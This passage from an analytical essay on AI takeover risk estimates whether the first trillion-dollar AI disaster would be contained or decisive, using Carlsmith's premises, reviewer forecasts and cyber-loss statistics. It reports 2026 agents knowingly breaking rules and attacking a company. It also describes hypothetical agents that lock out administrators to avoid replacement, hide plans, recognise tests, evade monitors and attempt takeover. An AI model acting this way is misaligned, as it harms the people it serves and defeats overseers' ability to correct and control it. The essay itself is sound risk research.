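The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems will do nothing seriously wrong until they can win. Agents that knew they were breaking rules attacked a real company, failed to achieve their goal and left a long record of their plans. People recovered easily and learned a good deal from the incidents.

But the July agents had almost nothing to gain from waiting. Each had a limited budget and would stop running within days, after which it could no longer pass the test. In the wait-or-strike model, their chance of success later was close to zero. Many also had little to lose, because they thought that seeing a forbidden answer had already ruined their score. Even a patient planner would act at once under these conditions, so the incident cannot show whether a system with longer-term aims would wait.

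A system seeking lasting power, by contrast, would have reason to avoid setting off an alarm by overloading a shared service, or writing out its plans where its developer could read them. If a careful system of this kind existed in 2026, the public record of incidents might look exactly as it does now. Eighty visible failures by impulsive agents are therefore not evidence for or against the existence of patient ones.

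Tests designed to find patient systems may miss them, because more capable models increasingly notice the signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to what developers expect. OpenAI acknowledged this in December, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. If a test finds no problem, the model may be safe, or it may only have recognised the test.

The July transcripts do give some evidence about abilities that a takeover would need. The agents cooperated readily, which Hubinger's critic had doubted similar AI systems would do, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice them leaving the useful work to others. When its own time was running out, the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, working towards a result it would not be there to see. However, OpenAI had trained the research model for teamwork,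 and the agents had little reason to compete. They might have cooperated less if only one of them could pass.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their teamwork. They sometimes gave each other less than a minute to object to a risky step, and their largest projects all depended on a grader that OpenAI had never switched on. The argument that the most foolish system attacks first assumes that systems make mistakes independently, but this error spread through the group. Hundreds of near-copies that read the same paper and share the same message board may all be wrong in the same direction. They could attack together and fail if they all overrated their chances of a takeover, while people would see no early attempt if they all underrated them.

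## What could do a trillion dollars of damage?

No computer failure so far has come close to a trillion dollars of damage, but Carlsmith lists three other disasters for scale in a footnote. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident cost about $770 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A trillion-dollar AI incident would cost somewhat more than Chernobyl and about a sixteenth of the pandemic's estimated cost to the United States.

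Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold is in 2021 dollars, equivalent to about $1.23 trillion today. US consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024 and another 2.7% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.6% for 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*.

A trillion dollars is close to 1% of what the world produces in a year. World output was $98.4 trillion in 2021, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). It should pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecasts. The threshold has therefore fallen only slightly as a share of annual output, from 1.02% to 0.96%.

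How long it takes to lose $1.23 trillion of output depends on how much of the economy stops:

| What stops | Time until the loss reaches $1.23 trillion |
|---|---|
| All of world output | 3.5 days |
| A quarter of world output | 2 weeks |
| A tenth of world output | 5 weeks |
| Half of US output | 4 weeks |
| A tenth of US output | 20 weeks |

Losing a tenth of world output for one month would cost about $1.07 trillion, a little short of the adjusted threshold.

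Stopping that much work for that long is hard because people find ways around a blockage. Before the Iran war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points, or roughly $1.1 trillion, if supply had not adjusted. But Gulf exporters rerouted oil, producers elsewhere pumped more and countries drew on their stocks. This reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, or somewhat under $400 billion, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*. An AI system that blocked something equally important would reach the trillion-dollar threshold only if people couldn't adapt in the same way.

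### What counts as damage

Carlsmith doesn't define damage, and his comparisons measure different things. The Katrina figure is mostly destroyed property. Less than half of the Covid figure is lost output, and the rest is the value Cutler and Summers assigned to deaths and ill health. A reasonable estimate of the damage from an AI incident includes all of these and the cost of the response.

If each death counts as $10 million of damage, somewhat less than US regulators now use, about 123,000 deaths would reach the threshold without any damage to property. Some economists use lower values for people in poorer countries, so the same number of deaths could fall short of the threshold because of where the victims lived. It therefore makes sense to report the number of deaths as well as their dollar value.

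The response to an incident can cost more than the harm that prompted it. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers across the region queued for petrol. On a larger scale, a rogue agent might do $30 billion of damage before governments order cloud companies to switch off their servers. If the shutdown cuts world output by a quarter for two weeks, the incident passes the trillion-dollar threshold almost entirely because people still had enough control to order a shutdown.

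A brief fall in share prices shouldn't count. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares, but most of it came back within half an hour. Larger swings can also pass without destroying anything. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 7% during the day on 13 October 2026 and closed 5.5% down. A crash does real damage if banks then fail or companies cancel investments, but that damage should be measured as lost output, because adding the fall in share prices would count much of the same loss twice.

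Theft is harder to count, because one person's loss can be another's gain. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out many mistaken orders and lost the firm more than $460 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses this as an example of the upper end of losses from automation. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side of the deals, so the world lost far less. But if an AI system steals $460 million and keeps it, people have lost the use of the money and the system has gained it, so it seems right to count stolen money as damage until somebody recovers it.

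### From NotPetya to a payments attack

The usual example of a very expensive cyberattack is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in June 2017. It got into computers through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread from machine to machine and made their data unreadable. The hackers were targeting Ukraine, but the software also crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Estimates of the total damage are usually around $10 billion, about a hundredth of the trillion-dollar threshold.

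The NotPetya malware had no goals and could not plan. It spread far beyond its target because companies in many countries had connected their networks to offices in Ukraine. Harm can therefore spread worldwide without any attempt to take control, so the number of countries affected is poor evidence of a takeover attempt.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update by mistake, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. By one widely quoted estimate, the largest American companies lost about $5 billion.

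Even the damage from past failures can be uncertain. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, a period that includes the CrowdStrike outage. Its figures imply that the most expensive event of those years did between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of damage, less than half the widely quoted estimate for CrowdStrike alone.

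Nobody has seen a trillion-dollar cyberattack, so estimates of one come from models. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payment system used by financial companies, and estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

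These losses build up slowly. If the $3.5 trillion were spread evenly over the five years, the total would not pass $1 trillion until well into the second year. Lloyd's puts the combined chance of the three versions at just under 4% over five years. But it also describes the mildest as a once-in-30-years event, which would correspond to a chance of about 3% every year for that version alone.

The modelled damage also depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions. Lloyd's acknowledges that its scenarios involve attacks "which have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. Henderson and colleagues mention another study, which modelled six extreme cyberattacks and found losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. Even the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario costs about 60 times as much as the worst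 of those six. The Lloyd's scenario shows how a cyberattack could do a trillion dollars of damage, but it is only weak evidence that such an attack would happen.

### One system disrupts something everyone needs

An AI system could follow much the same path as the imagined payments attack. Suppose an agent checks for fraud in a network that handles card payments and wages in sixty countries. It learns that the company plans to replace it, locks out the administrators and blocks all payments until the company cancels the plan. The agent is only trying to avoid being replaced, but shops can't take card payments and employers can't pay their staff.

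Most of the damage comes from what happens after the attack. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's describes how losses spread from the companies under attack, which have to stop work and pay for repairs, to industries and supply chains that depend on the network. Productivity and consumer confidence also fall. The agent gains almost nothing from these losses, so its gain could be a tiny fraction of the damage.

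People would notice within minutes that payments had stopped, but they couldn't know that day how expensive the incident would become. An outage that cut world output by a tenth while it lasted would cause about $140 billion in direct losses if engineers restored payments after four days, and more than $1 trillion if they needed five weeks. The damage depends on how quickly they can repair the network as well as on what the agent did.

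Responders have no such chance with some kinds of damage. The storage agent that destroys the only backups of thousands of banks and hospitals does the harm as soon as it deletes them, even if customers take several days to discover it. Deleting the agent an hour later would protect any records it hadn't reached, but wouldn't bring back the ones it had destroyed. Physical damage can be just as hard to undo. If an attack only switches off a power station, operators may restore it within hours, but if it burns out large transformers, a region may wait months for replacements.

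Humans would usually keep control in such cases, because they could disconnect the agent and use other equipment. But disconnecting it may be too expensive. If the only way to remove the fraud agent is to shut down the payment network for a month, the company may decide to leave it in place. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that people will leave AI systems with some of the power they have seized because correcting the problem would cost too much. A system with no goals beyond its job might then cause no further trouble, but one with larger goals would be well placed to pursue them.

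### A thousand smaller crimes

Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold also applies to the total damage from many separate incidents. About 1,230 incidents at $1 billion each would reach the threshold after adjusting it for inflation to today's prices. One agent might empty a company's accounts to pay for servers, and another might sabotage a factory whose managers want to switch the agent off.

For comparison, Henderson and colleagues build on a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. At that rate, a thousand such events would take 1,250 years. To reach a thousand in ten years, AI systems alone would have to cause them 125 times as often.

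Each victim might notice its own loss within days, but the total could pass a trillion dollars without anyone knowing. Companies often hide cyberattacks to protect their reputations. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, examined a database of 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020 and found the size of the loss for only 4,667. They think the apparent fall in events after 2016 mostly reflects slow reporting. An official adding up the losses from AI crimes would face the same gaps, and would also have to distinguish systems seeking power from criminals using AI and from systems making mistakes.

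People would keep control after each of these incidents, but if a thousand agents had each done a billion dollars of damage, people would have repeatedly contained the failures without fixing what caused them. They might also fail to recover everything the agents took. If each agent kept just $100 million in untraceable accounts, together they would hold $100 billion, more than most governments could raise at short notice, even though no single incident had looked like a takeover attempt.

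Incidents that look separate may have a common cause. When a widely used model fails, every company that relies on it can lose money at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that this makes such losses very hard to insure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* adds that an AI company can't reduce this risk by finding more customers, because the same faulty update would reach all of them.

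Suppose 40,000 companies use one model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a failure that costs it $31 million. If the failures are independent, about 40 companies suffer one each year, costing a total of about $1.2 billion. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, there is no damage in most years, but once in a thousand years the damage is about $1.2 trillion. The average cost per year is the same in both cases, but only the shared fault can produce a year in which damage passes a trillion dollars.

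### When the largest loss dominates

Even without a shared fault, a thousand losses of about the same size would be unusual. Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Wealth is similar, since one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand may own more than everyone else combined.

In the data that Shevchenko and colleagues studied, 85% of the losses were below $2 million and only 0.17% were above $1 billion. The median loss was about $108,000, but the average was about $16.8 million, roughly 160 times as much. The largest 0.5% of losses totaled about as much as all the others combined.

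One common way to describe such losses is a power law. The chance that a loss is larger than *x* is then proportional to

*x*⁻ᵇ,

where a smaller *b* means that extreme losses are more common. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a power law fits events with several victims. They used Google's Gemini to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims, and they ranked these by the number of victims because the claims didn't show the full economic loss. They found a power law plausible, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times rarer. That corresponds to a *b* between about 0.7 and 0.85.

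If losses from AI incidents followed the same pattern, a thousand incidents of at least $1 billion would typically include some that were far larger:

| Size of loss | Number of incidents if each tenfold step is 5 times rarer | Number if each step is 7 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Above $10 billion | 200 | 143 |
| Above $100 billion | 40 | 20 |
| Above $1 trillion | 8 | 3 |

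Between three and eight of the thousand incidents would each do a trillion dollars of damage. If the incidents are independent, the chance that none of them does is only about 5%, even at the lower figure. The world would therefore almost certainly pass the threshold long before the thousandth incident, with one or two incidents causing most of the damage.

When *b* is below 1, the total of many losses is on average only 1/(1 − *b*) times the largest one, which is about 3.3 times when *b* is 0.7 and 6.7 times when *b* is 0.85. As a rough guide, a total of $1.23 trillion would include a single loss of about $180 billion to $370 billion. Apart from the Covid pandemic, an event of that size would be among the most expensive disasters of recent decades. People would probably remember it later and forget the hundreds of smaller ones.

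Total losses also grow faster than the number of years. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied how many people's personal details were lost in each data breach and found a *b* of about 0.7. They calculated that the total after *t* years then grows in proportion to *t* to the power 1/*b*, so doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7. A longer period has more events and also a better chance of including one far larger than any before it. Ten years of fairly low losses are therefore little evidence that losses will be low over the next ten.

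It is uncertain whether the tail is this heavy. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that some kinds of cyber loss have no finite average, which is what a *b* below 1 implies. For these losses, new extremes keep pushing the average up as records grow longer. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a finite average. Police complaints may seldom capture a loss that spreads across many companies and countries, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

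The pattern must also stop somewhere, because nobody can lose more than exists. People can make it stop earlier. An agent that steals from a company can take only what the company has, and a bank can limit how much leaves an account in a day. If such limits kept every incident below $2 billion, it would take more than 500 incidents to do a trillion dollars of damage. People would then have to be very good at limiting each incident but very bad at preventing the next, which would be an odd combination. Such limits are also easier to set for theft than for sabotage, which can do far more damage than the value of anything the agent takes.

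All of this evidence comes from attacks by humans, who usually wanted money. AI systems that seek power may choose different targets, and many copies of one model might each cause similar losses if they have similar jobs. Even so, the evidence is a reason to doubt that a trillion dollars of damage would come from a thousand incidents of equal size.

### A takeover attempt that fails

An AI attempting a takeover can do damage on purpose. Carlsmith suggests that it might compromise banks, government agencies and communication channels to weaken people's ability to respond. It might also threaten people with weapons, or attack their supplies of food, water and power. Automated factories and power grids would be easier to take over than ones that need human workers.

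Even if an AI system did only modest damage itself, stopping it could make the incident one of the most expensive disasters in history. The system might have hidden copies in so many places that the only safe response is what Carlsmith calls a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Replacing a billion computers at $1,000 each would cost a trillion dollars, not counting the work that people couldn't do in the meantime.

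A failed attempt can also cost almost nothing, as when the engineer at the small software firm notices the altered logging tool the next morning. The cost depends on how far the system gets and how crude the remedy has to be.

The damage would probably appear faster than in the other cases where humans keep control, because a system that attacks openly has a reason to overwhelm people before they can organise. Its preparations might have gone unnoticed for months. People could lose control of whole industries during the attack but would regain it by the end. The incident would be the start of a takeover without being decisive.

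Some attempts may end without a clear winner. A system that controls dangerous weapons might be unable to rule the world, while people might be unable to attack it without enormous losses. Carlsmith imagines the two sides could reach a compromise or confine the system to a limited domain. He considers this dire and doubts it would be stable, since the system would still have reasons to gain more power and more chances to do so. The damage might stop at, say, $2 trillion for years without anyone knowing whether the attempt had failed.

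### A takeover that succeeds

A successful takeover could begin with the same attacks on power grids and banks, and the damage could pass a trillion dollars within days. People might still be able to win at that point, or they might already have lost.

If the system gained its power peacefully, a takeover could also do very little damage until it was complete. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might eventually be able to operate openly, perhaps with the support or tolerance of some humans. World output might rise throughout. Once the system also controlled the weapons and the power supply, it might achieve its goals with a single credible threat.

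After that, dollars soon stop being a useful measure. If everyone died, valuing each life at $10 million would give a loss of more than $80,000 trillion, over 600 times what the world produces in a year, but nobody would be left to bear it. If people survived but lost control to the AI system, it might keep them fed and the economy growing. Economists could then record no damage, even though humans could no longer decide anything important.

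The damage may therefore pass a trillion dollars before people lose control, on the day they lose it, or years later. Suppose people lose the ability to stop an AI system in March, and the economy grows normally for the rest of the year. The following spring, the system begins to clear farmland for data centres, and food shortages push the damage past a trillion dollars by summer. The first incident anyone recognised as large would then have come more than a year after the last chance to stop the system.

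## Which kind of incident would probably cross the threshold first?

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is an upper limit on the chance that the first trillion-dollar incident is decisive, because that figure also includes cases where people lose power in later incidents. If later incidents account for half of the disempowerment, the chance is 20%, and if they account for three quarters, it is 10%.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy, read it the same way. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he says that a single error could lead directly to permanent disempowerment, or people could fix early disasters in ways that do little to prevent later ones. Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel's summary was basically what he meant.

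Strictly, the ceiling applies to whichever incident brings the total damage above a trillion dollars. It could be higher for the first incident that does a trillion dollars of damage by itself. If such an incident happens in only 80% of the histories in which the total passes a trillion, and people lose power only in that 80%, the ceiling is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%.

### What the other estimates count

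Soares's best-known estimate, a 77% chance of existential catastrophe, comes from a three-step version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave an 85% chance that people can build APS systems by 2070, a 95% chance that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and a 95% chance that the misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe. None of these steps includes the trillion-dollar threshold, so the estimate doesn't indicate whether a contained disaster would come before the catastrophe.

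Soares also gave quick estimates for all six premises, which multiply to about 69%. He put premise 5 at 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, but his figure is also only an upper limit on the chance that the first incident is decisive. He expects few contained disasters on this scale, and he expects people to fail to make use of any that occur. He doesn't say how much each expectation contributes to the 95%.

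Eleven other reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers. They include the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. The table also gives figures from a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| | Premise 4: a trillion dollars of damage | Premise 5: permanent disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
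|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (six premises) | 95% | 95% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 1% |
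| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Above 80% | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |

The median of the twelve reviewers for premise 5 is 57%, somewhat above Carlsmith's figure. Wallace and the software engineer both put the overall risk at only 2%, but both think that permanent disempowerment would probably follow a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace's total is low mainly because he thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070. The engineer expects warning shots to prevent most large failures, and apparently thinks that any that still happened would be very hard to stop.

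Each answer assumes that the earlier premises are true, which makes it hard to answer well when the reviewer thinks they are false. For example, Thorstad gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, so his 0.5% for premise 5 applies to a world that he thinks will almost certainly never exist.

The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's own figures, and Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, adopted three of the six unchanged. For premise 5 he mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment and left out cases where systems with slightly wrong goals take over and run things tolerably well, so his 20% covers a narrower range of outcomes than Carlsmith's 40%. Garfinkel found it unclear which outcomes counted. He gave the example of a world run by digital copies of human minds, and Carlsmith agreed that some versions of it were borderline.

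Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected the superforecasters' answers under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. The survey closely resembled the one the reviewers completed. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of those final answers, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

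Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and about a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment. By these estimates, humanity keeps some power in about 19 out of 20 cases where the damage passes a trillion dollars, compared with one in 20 by Soares's.

The 5% may be too low even as a summary of what the superforecasters believe. Their medians for all six premises multiply to an overall risk of only 0.2%, but when they estimated that risk directly, their median was 1%. Their figure for premise 5 would have to be about 24% to account for the whole gap. Similarly, Garfinkel said in a discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his total of 0.4% surprised him, because he would have guessed a couple of percent.

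Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate exercise, used a much higher threshold, with AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of all humans within five years. At $10 million per death, that is over 6,000 times the trillion-dollar threshold. Superforecasters gave this a 2.13% chance of happening by 2100, and AI experts gave it 12%. The definition includes deliberate misuse by people and applies whether or not survivors are still in control, so these forecasts also don't show which kind of disaster would come first. One participant said their group hardly argued, so the gap between superforecasters and experts may not be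 the result of a long debate.

All of these figures date from 2023 or earlier, before the agent incidents of 2026, and none is an estimate of whether the first large incident would be decisive. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate premise, which would have made the surveys much more relevant to that question.

### How long, and how often?

A direct estimate would have to include the considerations raised in the exchange between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could well do as much damage as climate change, but people would very likely stop it before it took over. He expects rival systems to hold each other in check, as countries and companies do now, and says governments could also send the navy to intercept chip shipments or destroy data centres with missiles. He thinks people are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He cites American officials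 who suspended a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading.

Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems helps people only while people are strong enough to compete. He imagined a world run by powerful systems that each wanted clicks on a different website. They would keep each other in check, but humans would no longer matter to any of them. He also doubted that control over chips would be enough, because running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. He thought that defences of this kind would mostly be temporary unless people learned to align more capable systems.

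Much of this disagreement is about how long AI systems will be able to do enormous damage without being able to win. Call this period *T*, in months. The other important quantity is how often a system tries something during that period, does a trillion dollars of damage and fails. Call the average number of such disasters per month *r*. If they happen at random, the chance of at least one contained disaster before any system can win is

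1 − e^(−*rT*).

With an *r* of 0.05, or about a 5% chance each month, this is 70% if the period lasts 24 months and 14% if it lasts three. The inputs are only illustrations, and both matter a great deal:

| Monthly rate | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| 5% | 14% | 45% | 70% | 83% |
| 20% | 45% | 91% | 99% | Over 99% |

Soares and Carlsmith gave rough hints about the length of the period. Soares thought that once AI could contribute significantly to AI research, the "endgame" might last three months or three years. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems capable enough to teach researchers about the real problem. Neither was describing *T* exactly, because systems might speed up AI research well before they could do a trillion dollars of damage, and researchers might learn a lot from systems that could never do that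 much damage.

When the length of the period is uncertain, using its average length overstates the chance of a contained disaster. If three months and three years are equally likely, the chance at a 5% monthly rate is the average of 14% and 83%, or about 49%. Using the average length of 19.5 months would give 62%. The figures differ because a very short period lowers the chance more than an equally likely long one raises it.

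The model can also convert the figures for premise 5 into lengths of time. This assumes that a trillion-dollar incident is certain to happen eventually, and that it is always decisive if it comes after the period *T* ends. At a 5% monthly rate, a 95% chance that the first incident is decisive means that *T* is about one month. A 40% chance means about 18 months, and a 5% chance means five years. Soares, Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave only upper limits, so each figure is the shortest period consistent with their answer. They may not have thought about it this way, but the comparison shows how far apart they are.

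Even if the period ends without a contained disaster, a takeover might not follow. Developers might have learned to align their systems by then, or the systems might not seek power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that misaligned systems ever do a trillion dollars of damage after the period ends, and an 80% chance that the first incident is decisive if they do. With a *T* of 24 months and the 5% rate, there is a 30% chance of no contained disaster during the period, so the chance that a decisive incident comes first is 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%. With a *T* of three months, it is 34%.

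Judging by past cyber losses, a 5% monthly chance of a contained trillion-dollar disaster looks high rather than cautious. The pattern of those losses suggests that only three to eight in every thousand incidents above $1 billion would pass $1 trillion. To reach 5% a month, AI systems would have to cause about 75 to 200 incidents above $1 billion every year. If they caused two a month, the chance of a contained trillion-dollar disaster within two years would be only 13% to 32%. The true chance could be higher, because a system that is trying to gain power may do more damage per attempt than a human thief.

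The lack of any such disaster so far is weak evidence of how likely one is. It isn't clear that any system can do a trillion dollars of damage yet, so the period of risk may not have begun. Even if it had, a year without a disaster would be only about 1.6 times as likely at a 1% monthly rate as at a 5% monthly rate.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula counts only disasters that reach a trillion dollars by themselves, but Carlsmith's threshold also includes damage that accumulates from smaller incidents. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that people might not correct every power grab that falls short of a takeover. An AI system that copies itself onto the internet and quietly makes money might become one of many problems the world lives with. Suppose such systems cost $5 billion in the first month and the monthly damage doubles every six months. Even without any spectacular event, the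 total would pass $1.23 trillion, the threshold in today's money, in the thirtieth month.

Earlier, smaller losses also reduce how large a later incident must be to push the total over the threshold. If they run at $20 billion a month for two years, they total $480 billion, and a $750 billion incident is then enough.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same, although people learn from incidents. If the rate starts at 5% a month but improved security halves it every year, the chance of a contained disaster in the first two years falls from 70% to 48%. Even with no time limit, the chance would rise only to about 58%. More capable AI systems could instead raise the rate.

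A lower rate could be good news, because the same security might also make takeovers harder and so lengthen the period, or stop both kinds of incident altogether. But if it stops only clumsy attacks, there will be fewer large incidents, and a larger share of them will be decisive. This may be why the anonymous engineer gave 10% for premise 4 and 90% for premise 5.

AI systems may choose when to act. If nine in ten of the systems that would otherwise attack early decide to wait, the monthly chance of a contained disaster falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of one within two years falls from 70% to 11%. The waiting systems could also all react to the same crisis, in which case a constant monthly rate would poorly describe the pattern of attacks, such as none for 20 months and then six in a week.

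### Ranking the four routes

The order below assumes that misaligned AI systems eventually cause a trillion dollars of damage. "Gradual" means systems spend several years able to do enormous damage but unable to win, and "very fast" means they spend at most a few months in that position.

| How the damage passes a trillion dollars | Gradual growth | Very fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from several incidents adds up | 1 | 4 |
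| One system disrupts something everyone needs | 2 | 3 |
| A takeover attempt fails | 3 | 2 |
| A takeover succeeds | 4 | 1 |

With gradual growth, accumulated damage crosses the threshold first because the total can reach it before any single incident does. The power law for cyber losses allows a rough check. If each tenfold increase in size makes an incident five times rarer, it takes an average of about 60 incidents above $1 billion to bring the total past $1.23 trillion. Each has about a 1 in 145 chance of exceeding $1.23 trillion, so a single incident that large crosses the threshold about 40% of the time (60/145). If each tenfold increase makes incidents seven times rarer, the figure is about 25%. In the remaining 60% to 75% of cases, smaller incidents cross it together.

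If only single trillion-dollar incidents count, one large disruption would probably cross the threshold first. It requires a system with access to something important and a reason to misuse it, but no wider ambition.

A failed takeover attempt would cross the threshold only if the system sought control over a great deal, misjudged its chances, and still got far enough to do enormous damage or force people into an extremely expensive response. The forum participant who put the chance of crimes such as embezzlement at 90% gave a failed takeover only 20%. But failed takeovers might cause many of the largest single losses, because a system trying to defeat humanity has a reason to attack several essential services at once.

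If AI improves gradually, a successful takeover ranks last because the other three routes have years to cross the threshold before it. This is the least secure part of the ranking. If the chance of a contained trillion-dollar disaster is 1% a month, there is a 79% chance that two years pass without one. If smaller losses also stay low, perhaps because nearly all the dangerous systems are patient, a takeover could easily be the first large incident even if AI improves gradually.

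If growth is very fast, accumulated damage is the least likely to cross the threshold first. To reach $1.23 trillion in three months, separate incidents would have to cost an average of $410 billion a month. A single disruption also becomes less likely, because organisations need time to give new systems important jobs. Carlsmith expects long delays between developing an advanced system and using it widely, and doubts that an army would put the first one in charge of its nuclear weapons. But older systems would still be running payment networks and power grids, and one of them could fail badly during those months.

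A failed takeover attempt seems slightly more likely than a disruption to cross the threshold first. A system that expects a stronger rival within weeks has a reason to act before it is ready, and a frightened government might shut down much of the internet to stop it. Someone who thinks AI systems rarely want that much power would reasonably expect a disruption first.

A successful takeover comes first because there is so little time for a contained disaster to happen before it. If the chance of a contained trillion-dollar disaster is 5% a month and some system becomes able to win after three months, there is an 86% chance that no such disaster has happened by then. The defenders would also have had little time to prepare, though they might still win if they had access to the same new systems and could trust them. A developer that noticed how quickly its models were improving could also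 stop before any of them was able to take over.

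## Could responders tell which kind of incident they were facing?

If a city's water pumps stop, officials can soon count the homes without water. They will need much longer to find out whether the incident is isolated or the start of a takeover attempt, and at first they may not even know that an AI system is involved. A faulty software update, a criminal gang, a foreign army or an AI agent acting on its own could have stopped the pumps, and any of the three attackers might have used the same stolen password.

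Signs that an AI agent carried out an attack don't settle whether it was acting on its own, because people also use agents to attack things. For at least four days after Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, for example, nobody knew whose agent it was. An agent acting on its own could also leave a ransom demand so that investigators waste time looking for a gang.

Accidents are hard to rule out too. If an agent deletes a bank's backups, the server logs may look the same whether it misread an instruction or wanted to prevent its own replacement. Investigators might be able to tell which from the agent's written reasoning, but only if someone saved it and it was honest.

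A capable system with larger plans benefits from making its failure look like an ordinary fault, since people tend to stop searching once they have fixed one. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that the incident is isolated. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an incident is the start of a takeover attempt, then look for accomplices and find none. The chance falls to about 1% if an attacker would be clumsy enough to leave traces 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would be skilled enough to leave them just 20% of the time.

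Automated monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Running it again would help only with the 12.

OpenAI's new procedure gets around part of the problem by making a pause the default. An AI system reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't need to know what the agents are doing before they act. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. The rule also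 works because pausing a test disrupts little, and nobody could run a national payment network that way.

### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

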